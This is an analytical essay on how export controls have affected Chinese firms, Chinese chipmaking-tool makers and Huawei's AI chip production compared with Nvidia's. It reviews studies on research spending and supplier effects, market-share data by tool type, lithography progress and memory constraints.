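*Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) matched listed Chinese firms with similar unlisted ones between 2015 and 2022 and found no increase in research spending, either in total or relative to firm size. The version published in July 2026, *Technology Sanctions and Firm R&D*, reports that firms under the strictest licensing policy received more financial support from the Chinese government, while those under looser policies built up inventories. South Korean chipmakers also stockpiled Japanese photoresist.

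Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) found in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* that, on average, listing reduced a firm's revenue by 58 percent, its workforce by 33 percent and its total assets by 36 percent, but did not noticeably bring it closer to insolvency. The three researchers work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They had enough data for only 149 of the 1,227 listed Chinese firms and could not see whether a listed firm had moved business to a new company with a different name. If many did, the true losses were smaller.

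Yet Albertson and colleagues also cite four recent papers that found more research or patenting among listed firms. These findings conflict with Hayakawa and Yang's, perhaps because the samples and years differ, and nobody seems to have reconciled them.

The results agree better on suppliers. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) found that American sanctions hurt the Chinese firms they targeted and those firms' customers, while Chinese companies further up the supply chain became more productive and produced more original inventions. The finding on suppliers resembles the one after 2007 and fits the protective-tariff mechanism described at the start, in which local makers gain orders that used to go abroad. The paper also found that as the two countries' technology separated, Chinese firms patented more but earned less, as they were spending money to reinvent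 things they could once have bought.

However, listing is a poor test of whether a shortage creates a substitute, because it takes American technology away from one firm while its unlisted Chinese rivals can still buy it. The listed firm's lost revenue may have gone to one of those rivals. The 2007 rule restricted products instead of named firms, so it is the better guide to what happens when a whole country loses access.

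### Who lost the sales, and who gained them?

Crosignani and colleagues (2026) found that American suppliers became more likely to end their relationships with Chinese customers that came under export controls. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) reports that the suppliers' profits, market value and employment fell. The Chinese customers formed new relationships with Chinese and other non-American suppliers, which Albertson and colleagues say offset the loss of the American ones.

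Export controls can harm exporters beyond the sales they restrict. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a 2026 paper from the US Census Bureau, examines the controls the US placed on exports to Russia in 2014. Affected American firms later exported less of their other products, sold less to other countries and had smaller payrolls.

To see who gained, Bonnet and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied monthly exports of chips, wafers and chipmaking tools from seven economies between 2017 and August 2024. They compared exports of restricted products to China with exports of the same products to other countries and of unrestricted products to China. American chip exports to China fell by about 22 percent, though the estimate is imprecise. Exports of chipmaking tools from the other six economies rose by 66 percent, or about $11 billion a year.

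| Exporter | Change in tool exports to China |
|---|---|
| European Union | +139% |
| Singapore | +94% |
| Japan | +65% |
| Taiwan | −38% |
| South Korea, Malaysia | No clear change |

European and Japanese companies sold more machines to China, whereas in 2007 other foreign sellers had not made up for lost American goods. But the extra machines can't simply have replaced American ones, because American tool exports to China did not fall measurably. Chinese chipmakers seem to have been stocking up before the Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls in 2023, and equipping new factories that the government had planned for years.

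The study can't fully separate these motives, because a rush by Chinese buyers specifically for the restricted types of tool would look the same as an effect of the American rules. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for changes in Chinese demand for broader groups of products, their estimate fell from 66 percent to about 37 percent. The customs codes also combine machines that China could still buy with more advanced ones that it couldn't.

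Sales by third countries may have delayed a Chinese substitute, because a chipmaker that has just filled its factory with Dutch and Japanese machines has less need to try a local one. But if it bought those machines because it expected to lose access to them, it will also want a local supplier for its next factory.

### From a patent to a product that customers choose

The studies mostly agree that restrictions change what firms work on. Patents rose among Chinese importers and their suppliers after 2007, among heavy users of rare earths outside China after 2010, and among the suppliers of sanctioned Chinese firms more recently. The evidence on research spending is weaker, because the 2007 increase disappears in comparisons of closely matched firms and the Entity List studies conflict. Studies that looked at the cut-off firms' finances usually found losses, from a few percent of sales under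 the 2007 rule to more than half of revenue for firms on the Entity List.

Juhász's study of French cotton spinning under Napoleon goes further than these modern studies because it measures installed spinning capacity and industrial output instead of patents. But spinners in the protected regions were adopting a method that already worked in Britain. The study is good evidence that protection can cause large-scale production of a known technology, and much weaker evidence that it can help producers match a leader who is still improving.

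Nobody has traced how a modern export control led from lost imports, through research, to a product that sells because of its price and quality. Doing so would require comparing the prices, quality and sales of Chinese-made versions of the controlled goods with those of Chinese-made versions of similar goods that could still be imported. Exports would be an especially useful measure, since a buyer in Brazil or Poland has no patriotic reason to prefer a Chinese lathe. The customs records used in the 2007 study cover Chinese exports as well as imports, so a first attempt looks feasible.

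Bonnet and colleagues found that after the American controls, Chinese exports of the restricted types of chip fell by about 18 percent relative to closely related products. Exports of the restricted types of chipmaking tool fell by about 47 percent, though that estimate is imprecise. They suggest that Chinese factories were selling to customers at home instead. That is plausible, since those customers had lost some of their foreign suppliers, but exports would also have fallen if the products were not good enough to sell abroad.

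## How far has China replaced foreign chipmaking tools since 2019?

By 2025 Chinese firms supplied about a third of the machines in China's chip factories, but hardly any of the lithography machines. They have gained most in etching, deposition and polishing. There is good evidence that fear of American controls made Chinese factories try local machines sooner. It is harder to say whether the machines also improved sooner, because China was paying to develop them well before 2019, and the later controls cut Chinese toolmakers off from foreign parts and advice.

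### The controls from 2019 to late 2026

Engineers name each generation of chips after a size in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means a newer generation. TSMC started making 7 nm chips in 2018 and now makes 2 nm ones. Chinese foundries are still at 7 nm, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. The controls that helped to keep them there came in stages:

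- May 2019: The United States puts Huawei on its Entity List.
- July 2019: Under American pressure, the Dutch government withholds the licence ASML needs to ship an EUV machine to SMIC, China's largest foundry company. It would have been the first in China.
- August 2020: The United States extends its rules to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American technology.
- December 2020: SMIC joins the Entity List and loses access to American tools that only chips of 10 nm and below require.
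- October 2022: The United States restricts advanced chips, and the tools to make them, for the whole of China. It also bars Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips.
- July and September 2023: Japan and then the Netherlands begin to require licences for more of their advanced chipmaking tools, including some DUV machines.
- December 2024: The United States adds many Chinese toolmakers to the Entity List and restricts sales of HBM.
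- September 2025: The United States extends the Entity List to companies that listed firms own. It suspends the change in November, and the suspension now runs to 10 January 2027, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026).
- Early 2026: The United States approves sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's better AI chips.
- November 2026: A new American rule requires licences for chips in overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. It also tightens the checks on foundries that make advanced chips for unapproved designers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

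Congress is considering a much stricter measure, the MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026. It would ban sales of immersion DUV machines, the most capable kind of DUV, to SMIC, Huawei and three other Chinese chipmakers. Tom's Hardware reports that it would also ban servicing the machines they already have, and give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt the same rules. At the end of November, five EU countries backed the Dutch government's opposition to the bill, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU's trade chief said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

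### Chinese toolmakers' share of the world market

In *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, Dohmen and Feldgoise (2026) give Chinese firms' share of world sales for each type of tool in 2025. An earlier analysis by CSET, where both work, provides the baseline.

| Type of tool | What it does | Chinese share of world sales, 2019 | Chinese share, 2025 | Leading country's share, 2024 |
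|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing | Flattens the wafer between steps | 1.5% (in 2022) | 12.6% | United States, 60% |
| Etching and cleaning | Cuts patterns into the wafer and removes residue | Under 3% | 10.2% | United States, 59% (dry etching only) |
| Deposition | Coats the wafer with thin films | 2% | 9.8% | United States, 61% |
| Lithography | Prints the patterns | Near zero | 0.2% | Netherlands, 79% |

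Chinese firms also gained 2.8 percentage points of the market in 2025 for ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into the wafer to change how it conducts electricity. They had lost share in that market over the previous five years. But they lost share in every major type of tool for testing and packaging finished chips.

The polishing figure comes almost entirely from one company, Hwatsing, which grew out of research at Tsinghua University. The Chinese share of that market rose from 1.5 percent in 2022 to almost 11 percent in 2023, right after the October 2022 rules. Given the timing, the controls may have caused the rise, but a single firm can also grow that fast when it finally gets its product right.

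China bought part of its share of the chipmaking tool market instead of building it. In 2024, Chinese firms had 35 percent of world sales of dry stripping tools, which remove leftover light-sensitive coating. The largest of these firms is Mattson Technology, an American company that a Beijing state investor acquired in 2016. Mattson makes little difference to China's overall share, because the dry stripping market was worth only about $300 million in 2024, compared with $18.5 billion for dry etching.

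The figures may also be too low, because they rely on toolmakers' reported revenue. CSET's data leave out tools that a company makes only for itself, and Huawei, which supports several young toolmakers, may build some machines for factories in its own network.

### Why other figures are so much higher

Chinese machines make up 35 percent of the equipment in Chinese chip factories, up from about 25 percent a year earlier, according to the Chinese research firm Jiwei, whose 35 percent figure often appears in news reports. According to ETNews's *One in Three Machines in Chinese Chip Factories Is "Made in China"* (2026, in Korean), Jiwei also found that Chinese suppliers received only about 23 percent of what Chinese chipmakers spent on new tools in 2025.

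The two figures differ because Chinese factories buy the cheaper kinds of machine at home and the most expensive ones abroad. If both figures described the same 100 machines, the 35 Chinese ones would account for 23 percent of the spending and the 65 foreign ones for 77 percent, so the average foreign machine would cost about 1.8 times as much as the average Chinese one. One of ASML's immersion DUV machines costs nearly $90 million, enough to raise the foreign average above the Chinese one.

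The 35 percent seems to cover only machines installed in 2025, though this isn't entirely clear. *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) gives the figure for tools "installed at fabs in China in 2025", which could mean only that year's installations. ETNews instead describes it as a share of all the machines already in factories, which would imply a rise that is hard to believe. If 25 of every 100 machines were Chinese at the end of 2024, factories would have had to add about 40 more in 2025, 24 of them Chinese, to reach 35 percent.

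Chinese toolmakers have a smaller share of the world market than of the Chinese market, because they sell almost nothing abroad. In 2023 they had 3.2 percent of sales worldwide and 9.6 percent of sales in China, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by Gregory Allen. If all their sales were in China, then China bought about a third of the world's tools that year. At that ratio, a 10 percent share of world sales of etching tools would be about 30 percent of the Chinese market for them.

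Switching between measures can exaggerate the trend. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell, says that the Chinese share was 10 to 15 percent before the controls and "surged from 25 percent to 35 percent" between 2024 and 2025. The later numbers match Jiwei's count of machines, but the earlier ones look like estimates of spending. Measured by spending throughout, the share rose from between 10 and 15 percent to about 23 percent. The three researchers also say that China beat its official target of 30 percent for 2025. China fell short of 30 percent when measured by spending, and in any case the target that Allen quotes from the 2015 plan covered only tools for 20 to 14 nm chips.

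Even the slower rise is substantial. For 2023, Allen put Chinese toolmakers' share at 9.6 percent and the research firm Bernstein estimated 15 percent. Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025) reports 21 percent for the second quarter of 2025, so the share seems to have grown by at least 40 percent in about two years. But more than three-quarters of the money still went abroad, and in 2024 China spent $38 billion with just five foreign toolmakers.

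### Why etching and deposition came first

A chip factory can introduce a Chinese etching machine gradually by putting it beside the foreign ones, running the same step on both and comparing the wafers. In Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*, an engineer at Naura, China's largest toolmaker, said that chipmakers give local suppliers the data and settings from their foreign machines to help the suppliers catch up. Industry executives said Chinese companies also buy foreign machines just to take them apart.

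Chinese firms have done best at the easier end of each category. Naura's share of world sales of tools for physical vapour deposition, an older way of coating wafers, rose from 1 percent in 2019 to 10 percent in 2024. But all Chinese firms together had less than 1 percent of sales in atomic layer deposition, which builds films one layer of atoms at a time and is needed for the most advanced chips.

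Lithography is harder because many difficult technologies have to work together. An ASML EUV machine positions the wafer to within a nanometre, about the width of four silicon atoms, and checks its position 20,000 times a second. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers. Some of the best are out of a competitor's reach. ASML bought Cymer, which makes its light sources, in 2013. It also owns almost a quarter of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes its mirrors and lenses and supplies EUV optics to nobody else.

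A Chinese competitor has to develop suppliers as well as a machine. The suppliers' materials can also be a problem. Chinese companies make less than 1 percent of the photoresist for DUV lithography, according to AI Futures Project. South Korea's chipmakers also struggled to replace photoresist.

Factories are also more reluctant to try Chinese lithography machines than other Chinese tools, because a misplaced pattern can ruin all the earlier work on a chip, whereas a poor polishing machine affects one kind of step. In 2023 a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker "has ever dared to activate" a Chinese lithography machine "in their fabs".

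Inspection has some of the same difficulties. An inspection tool has to find defects a few nanometres across on a disc 300 millimetres wide, fast enough not to hold up production, so it needs excellent optics and very precise movement. A factory also uses its inspection tools to check all its other machines, so it must be able to trust them to trace a fault to the machine that caused it. Nikkei Asia reports that SMIC and other chipmakers have replaced some of their foreign measuring tools. But *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) lists high-end measurement and lithography among the gaps that China has not closed.

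### The first Chinese immersion DUV machines

Immersion DUV machines put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which lets them print finer patterns. A factory can use them to make 7 nm chips by exposing the same layer several times. SMIC did this with ASML machines it had bought before the restrictions, according to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*. ASML had almost 99 percent of world sales of immersion machines in 2024.

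China has tried to build its own lithography machines since at least 2002, when the state-backed company SMEE began work in Shanghai. SMEE finished a prototype for 90 nm chips in 2011 but has sold hardly any of these machines. It has done better with simpler machines for packaging chips. An executive at another Chinese toolmaker told Nikkei Asia they had seen an SMEE machine that had been in a customer's factory for a year and "still doesn't work properly".

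In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company had started making immersion lithography machines. Reuters identified it as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, founded in 2023, which had taken in teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a lithography start-up with links to Huawei. The company planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC among the first customers. Reuters's source said the machine needed more testing and was still far from matching ASML's (The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, 2026).

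Five machines are too few to call "mass production." China relies on 343 DUV machines for its advanced chips, according to *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026). Another 25 by the end of 2027 would add about 7 percent, even if they worked as well as ASML's. Chiu wrote in late October that the Chinese machines were not yet ready for production, and that American and allied firms were speeding their progress by continuing to service equipment in China.

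In November SMEE said that its lithography machines for chip factories were moving into volume production and that more than 90 percent of their key components were Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). SMEE has an obvious interest in making these claims. Even if they are accurate, its machines could still depend on a single foreign component, as Alcatel found with its satellites.

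Forecasters disagree about China's progress in lithography machines, partly because they are predicting different milestones. The bank UBS expects China to produce immersion machines in high volume within two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). AI Futures Project expects machines good enough for 7 nm chips to be in large-scale commercial use only in the mid-2030s. One of its methods gives a date between 2033 and 2036 by treating Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype as comparable to ASML's 2007 machines and assuming that China will take as long as ASML did to get from there to 7 nm chips.

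Both forecasts could be right if the first machines made in volume are only good enough for older chips. China also has advantages that ASML lacked. It knows which approaches worked, can study hundreds of ASML machines, and has hired some of the people who built them. AI Futures Project acknowledges these advantages and says that increasingly capable AI could speed up the engineering, so its dates are better used as a starting point than as a prediction.

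### An EUV prototype that has not made a chip

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a government project in Shenzhen had completed an EUV prototype early that year. The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor. Former ASML engineers built it with parts from older ASML machines, and about 100 recent graduates take components apart to learn how to copy them. The prototype can generate EUV light, but by December it had not produced a working chip.

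By the stages set out at the start, the Chinese immersion DUV machine is at best a first working product, and the EUV machine has not reached that stage. ASML sent its first EUV machines to customers in 2006, but TSMC and Samsung began using the technology for commercial chips only in 2019. UBS thinks China is unlikely to have EUV tools within ten years. AI Futures Project's estimates for commercial production of 5 nm chips, the generation for which TSMC first relied on EUV in 2020, range from 2037 to 2044.

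China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41 percent in 2024 to 14 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Chipmakers in China had probably bought far more machines than they needed in 2024, because they expected tighter rules, and were now using up the stock. Domestic replacements are a less likely explanation, because Chinese firms had made almost no comparable machines by then.

### The memory maker that started early

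YMTC, China's main producer of flash memory, has gone further than most chipmakers in replacing foreign tools. According to TrendForce, American suppliers provided about half of its equipment before the US restrictions in 2022. Li (2026) reports in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* that the company now aims for 70 percent Chinese tools but still depends on foreign tools for its advanced chips.

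YMTC, which makes flash memory, is in a better position to replace foreign tools than a maker of processors. Flash memory gains capacity mainly by stacking more layers of cells, and the chips YMTC released in 2022 have over 200. Stacking requires a lot of deposition and etching, which Chinese toolmakers are good at, and relatively little of the finest lithography. The target is also much easier to reach if it is measured by the number of machines rather than by their cost.

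YMTC began replacing American equipment in 2019, when no significant American control applied to it. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on the project full time, according to a Nikkei Asia report that Allen cites, and the company formed several new partnerships with Chinese toolmakers. The United States had cut off the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE in 2018 and listed Huawei in 2019, and YMTC evidently thought it might be next. The controls on ZTE and Huawei therefore seem to have given Chinese toolmakers a large customer three years before the United States restricted YMTC's own purchases.

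### Would China have built these tools anyway?

China certainly intended to. A government plan of 2006 called for self-sufficiency in chip technology. In 2014 the government set up a national chip investment fund, usually called the Big Fund, with about $20 billion. It added a second fund of about $32 billion in 2019 and a third of $48 billion in 2024, with lithography among the third fund's priorities. A 2015 roadmap set targets for tools in particular:

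- By 2020, half of the tools for 90 to 32 nm chips should be Chinese.
- By 2025, China should make its own immersion DUV machines.
- By 2030, it should make its own EUV machines.

Allen argues from this history that the controls did not cause China's drive to replace foreign tools, and that no change in American policy would end it. He also cites the solar industry, where China now dominates the production of both silicon solar cells and the machines that make them, though the United States never restricted those machines. Naura is a leading Chinese supplier of equipment for both solar cells and chips. Allen attributes the difference between the two industries to the much greater complexity of chipmaking tools.

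He also collected research spending for the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers. It grew very fast from 2015, before the controls began, and somewhat more slowly after 2021. He suggests that the early controls made Chinese customers and officials more interested in local tools while leaving toolmakers free to buy American components and advice. The rules of 2022 and 2023 took away much of that help. But he accepts that the slowdown may have other causes, such as chipmakers filling their factories with stockpiled foreign machines.

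These arguments show that China would have had a chip tool industry without the controls, but they are less useful for estimating how large it would have been. The solar case shows that Chinese firms can catch up without controls when the machines are fairly simple, but not when SMIC would have replaced a good American etching machine with a worse Chinese one. Percentage growth in research spending also tends to slow as companies get bigger, so the slowdown after 2021 is weak evidence for either side.

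Some of the state support that Allen cites came too late to back up his argument. He gives $1.3 billion for Naura in 2021 as an example of support before the Biden administration's October 2022 controls, but that was two years after the Huawei listing and YMTC's decision to replace American tools. CSET found that China invested in toolmakers mainly through the second phase of the Big Fund, which dates from 2019. The government may have planned that money earlier, but it could also have been responding to what had happened to ZTE and Huawei.

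Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell think the controls clearly sped up China's shift to domestic suppliers by changing how customers behaved. For decades the Chinese government had pressed companies to buy Chinese chips, "with disappointing results". Local toolmakers also sold little before 2021, despite years of state support, because chipmakers did not want their machines. Official targets achieved little by themselves. China aimed to make 40 percent of the chips it used by 2020, but Chinese-owned firms made only 5.9 percent, according to Tiffert's *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism*.

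A Chinese toolmaker's executive told Nikkei Asia that most local machines were still worse than foreign ones, but that "at this stage, chipmakers have no choice." SMIC and the memory maker CXMT both lost a significant number of usable chips because of Chinese equipment, but continued the trials. They would probably not have accepted those losses if they could have counted on buying from Applied Materials, the American market leader. The combined revenue of China's five largest toolmakers rose by 473 percent between 2019 and 2024.

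Other factors also encouraged the switch. China was building many chip factories, so its toolmakers would have grown even without gaining market share. The government has reportedly told companies to buy local equipment, and a worldwide shortage of chipmaking tools has recently led more Chinese buyers to local suppliers, ETNews reports. Unlike the shortage, the government's instructions may partly be a response to the controls.

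Comparing types of tool doesn't settle the dispute. The United States first blocked China from buying EUV machines in 2019, and Chinese firms have made the least progress in lithography. Between 2019 and 2024 they gained 24 percentage points of the world market for testers of some of the simplest chips, which were never the main target of the controls. Both facts support Bernstein's view, quoted by Allen, that a product's complexity predicts China's progress better than controls do. But Chinese factories also had the least need for local machines in lithography, because they could still buy immersion DUV machines from ASML. They spent almost €9 billion with ASML in 2024. The strictest limits on these machines still apply to particular Chinese chipmakers rather than the whole country, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*.

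The two CSIS papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Allen accepts that the controls made Chinese companies and officials want local tools more, but points out that this doesn't mean China can make them. Shivakumar and his colleagues mostly have evidence that factories bought more local tools. Those purchases help toolmakers improve, as the infant-industry argument predicts, but the October 2022 rules made improvement harder by cutting off American components and experts.

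The controls probably brought forward the switch to Chinese etching, deposition and polishing machines by a few years. Those machines were nearly good enough, and the main obstacle was that nobody wanted to be the first to rely on them. The controls have also drawn more money and talent into lithography, but as of late 2026 there's no sign that Chinese chipmakers can do without ASML's machines.

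## Can China make enough AI chips of its own?

Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, can design a competitive processor but can't get enough good ones made. It is on course to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Together they will have less than 4 percent of the computing power of the chips Nvidia makes that year, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Chinese firms still have most of China's AI server market, because American rules keep out Nvidia's best products and nobody supplies enough to meet demand.

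### How Huawei lost one chip factory and found another

Huawei launched the Ascend 910 in August 2019 and called it the world's most powerful AI processor (Huawei 2019). Its specifications matched those of Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020, though CSET says it fell short in practice. TSMC made the 910 in Taiwan with a 7 nm process. That arrangement ended because, in May 2020, the United States began to require a licence for chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's own designs with American technology. A wider rule followed in August 2020.

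Huawei therefore already had a good Ascend design when the controls left it without a factory to make the chip. A second version, the 910B, first appeared in technical documents in October 2022, and SMIC could make it in China. Its official speed was 400 trillion calculations a second, up from 320 trillion for the original. But Huawei had changed what it counted, and the original would have scored 340 trillion by the new method, so the real gain was about 18 percent. By comparison, Nvidia's H100 was three times as fast as its predecessor, the A100.

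The 910B also had only 20 to 25 working cores, compared with 30 to 32 in its predecessor. CSET thinks either too many of the cores SMIC made were faulty, or Huawei shrank the chip to fit more chips on each wafer.

SMIC may have made fewer of the later chips than this history suggests. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, counts nearly three million Ascend dies that TSMC made in 2023 and 2024 in breach of the controls. (A die is a single piece of silicon, here the part that does the calculating.) McGuire thinks TSMC may have made most or even all of the 910Bs and the 910Cs that followed.

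TSMC could have made all the dies in Huawei's 910B and 910C chips. A 910B has one die and a 910C has two. Epoch estimates that Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025, and that it will make another 430,000 910Cs in 2026. Those chips need 2.4 million dies, or about 3 million if a fifth are lost in assembly, as Epoch assumes. This doesn't prove that SMIC made none, but it makes sales of the 910C poor evidence of what Chinese factories can do. A teardown of one 910C found TSMC dies and South Korean memory.

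The Ascend 950, Huawei's main chip for 2026, is a better test of China's own production because it depends much more on SMIC. By the measure American regulators use, it is less powerful than the 910C. It has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665, probably because a single flaw can ruin a die and large dies are more likely to have one. In Epoch's example, 70 percent of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same density of flaws, about 18 percent of the old Ascend dies would work, and about 35 percent of the new ones.

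### What 1.5 million chips amount to

Chip counts are a poor measure of computing power when one chip can do several times the work of another. Epoch therefore converts each company's output into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Average power per chip, 2026 | 0.6 H100-equivalents | 3.9 H100-equivalents |
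| Total computing power, 2026 | 880,000 H100-equivalents | 23 million H100-equivalents |

Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each is between six and seven times as powerful, so the total computing power of Nvidia's chips is about 26 times that of Huawei's. At the end of Epoch's range most favourable to Huawei, its total would be 6 percent of Nvidia's.

Epoch arrived at 1.5 million by adding up the memory Huawei can get, because memory limits production. The last column below is calculated from the figures of Epoch, which rates an Ascend 950 at about half an H100.

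| Chip | Number, 2026 | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower kind, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 40,000 |

Chips with foreign memory thus provide about 43 percent of the computing power that Huawei will produce in 2026, and chips with Chinese HBM provide about 14 percent. Epoch calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. Its total matches Huawei's own shipment forecast, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Epoch cites.

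Real performance is probably lower than these figures suggest, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. On paper, a 910C has about 80 percent of the performance of an H100. McGuire writes that researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found it performed about 60 percent as well as an H100.

Estimates of Huawei's production have been badly wrong. In mid-2025 the US Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. At the end of the year McGuire used 800,000 as a deliberately extreme case, twice the highest public estimate, and Epoch now thinks that number is about right. But this fourfold error makes little difference to the comparison with Nvidia, because even in McGuire's extreme case Huawei had only about 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025 and 4 percent in 2026.

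### Why memory is the limit in 2026

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) can supply an AI chip with data fast enough because thousands of tiny wires connect it to the processor. South Korean companies have made HBM for years, but China's main memory maker, CXMT, has only just begun.

Chinese firms accumulated about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the American controls of December 2024 took effect. Each Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for between one and two million chips. Epoch expects it to run out in 2026.

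CXMT is expanding its HBM production quickly but from a low base. At the end of 2025 it was starting about 5,000 wafers a month. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. A new wafer takes about five months to end up in a finished chip, so most of the expansion in 2026 comes too late for chips shipped that year. Epoch estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers.

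Huawei has partly designed around the shortage by making two versions of the Ascend 950 with the same processor but different memory. An AI model processes many words of a user's question at once, so it does a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data it fetches. It generates the answer one word at a time and has to fetch the data again for each word. The 950PR has slower memory, which matters less for processing questions, while the 950DT uses the scarce HBM, which is two and a half times as fast, for generating answers. The designers of the TaihuLight supercomputer had accepted a similar weakness ten years earlier, with a chip that could calculate much faster than it could fetch data.

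### Why weaker chips become the limit by 2028

More Chinese HBM will help Huawei much less than it might seem, because Nvidia will pair more computing power with each gigabyte. Epoch divides the gap in computing power between the two companies into differences in how much usable memory each has and how much computing power it pairs with each gigabyte. This comparison covers only the chips Huawei could make with Chinese HBM, so the gap is much larger than the 26-fold one for Huawei's whole output.

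| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Nvidia's advantage in total computing power | About 200 times | About 100 times |

The figures in the second row grow because TSMC can pack transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating, much more tightly than SMIC. Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, is made on a TSMC process with about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, while SMIC's best process in mass production has 113 million. SMIC's next process should increase density by only about 20 percent because the company still has to use DUV lithography. So Huawei must get most of its planned improvement from larger dies or from more dies in each package. Either way, a manufacturing mistake wastes more silicon. Nvidia is also enlarging its packages.

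The ninefold figure depends on Epoch's assumption that Nvidia's main chip in 2028 will have 256 gigabytes of memory, but early reports said about 1,000. If those reports were right, Nvidia would get only about a quarter as many chips from the same memory. Its advantage per gigabyte would be little more than twofold, its total advantage would be roughly 25-fold, and memory would still be Huawei's bigger problem in 2028. Nvidia's plans have reportedly moved towards less memory because HBM is scarce and expensive for everyone, which supports Epoch's assumption. Still, it is less certain when Huawei's main problem will change than that Huawei will be at a disadvantage overall.

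### How long will Huawei stay behind?

Epoch forecasts that Huawei's chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Huawei's Ascend 950, from 2026, is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should come close to Nvidia's B200 from late 2024.

This forecast assumes that Huawei will meet its published plans, which is optimistic. It also assumes that Nvidia will keep improving its chips at about the planned rate and that China will not have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, which fits China's slow progress in lithography so far.

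Huawei has since said, in September 2026, that the 960DT, the first version of its next chip, would arrive in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). The 960DT is now due three quarters earlier than planned. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the 960PR will also be twice as fast as expected at FP4 arithmetic, which uses very short, imprecise numbers to save time.

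The new schedule makes Epoch's 2027 forecast out of date. Epoch expected Nvidia's best chip to be 17.5 times as powerful as Huawei's that year, based on 35 petaflops for Rubin and 2 for the Ascend 950. If Huawei releases a chip early in 2027 that is twice as fast as the 950, the ratio falls to about 9. With the faster 960PR, it would be between 4 and 5, but only for FP4 work.

In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, written for Epoch, Somala and Bye (2026) took the new schedule into account and still expect Huawei to be around four years behind Nvidia in 2030, in both chip performance and total output. Releasing chips earlier does not increase the supply of memory for them. Huawei admitted at the same event that it could not make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

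Forecasts of Huawei's total output vary more, mainly because they make different assumptions about memory:

- **Chinese HBM only.** Huawei makes about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Even at the extremes of Epoch's range, Nvidia makes more than 20 times as much.
- **Ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM.** Huawei makes about 11 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 11 percent. Epoch considers smuggling on that scale implausible, since the memory would cost more than $40 billion.
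- **A very fast Chinese expansion.** Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. This requires China to start 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of that year, when some analysts expect 1.4 million.

In the last of these cases, Huawei would make less computing power in 2030 than Nvidia is making in 2026.

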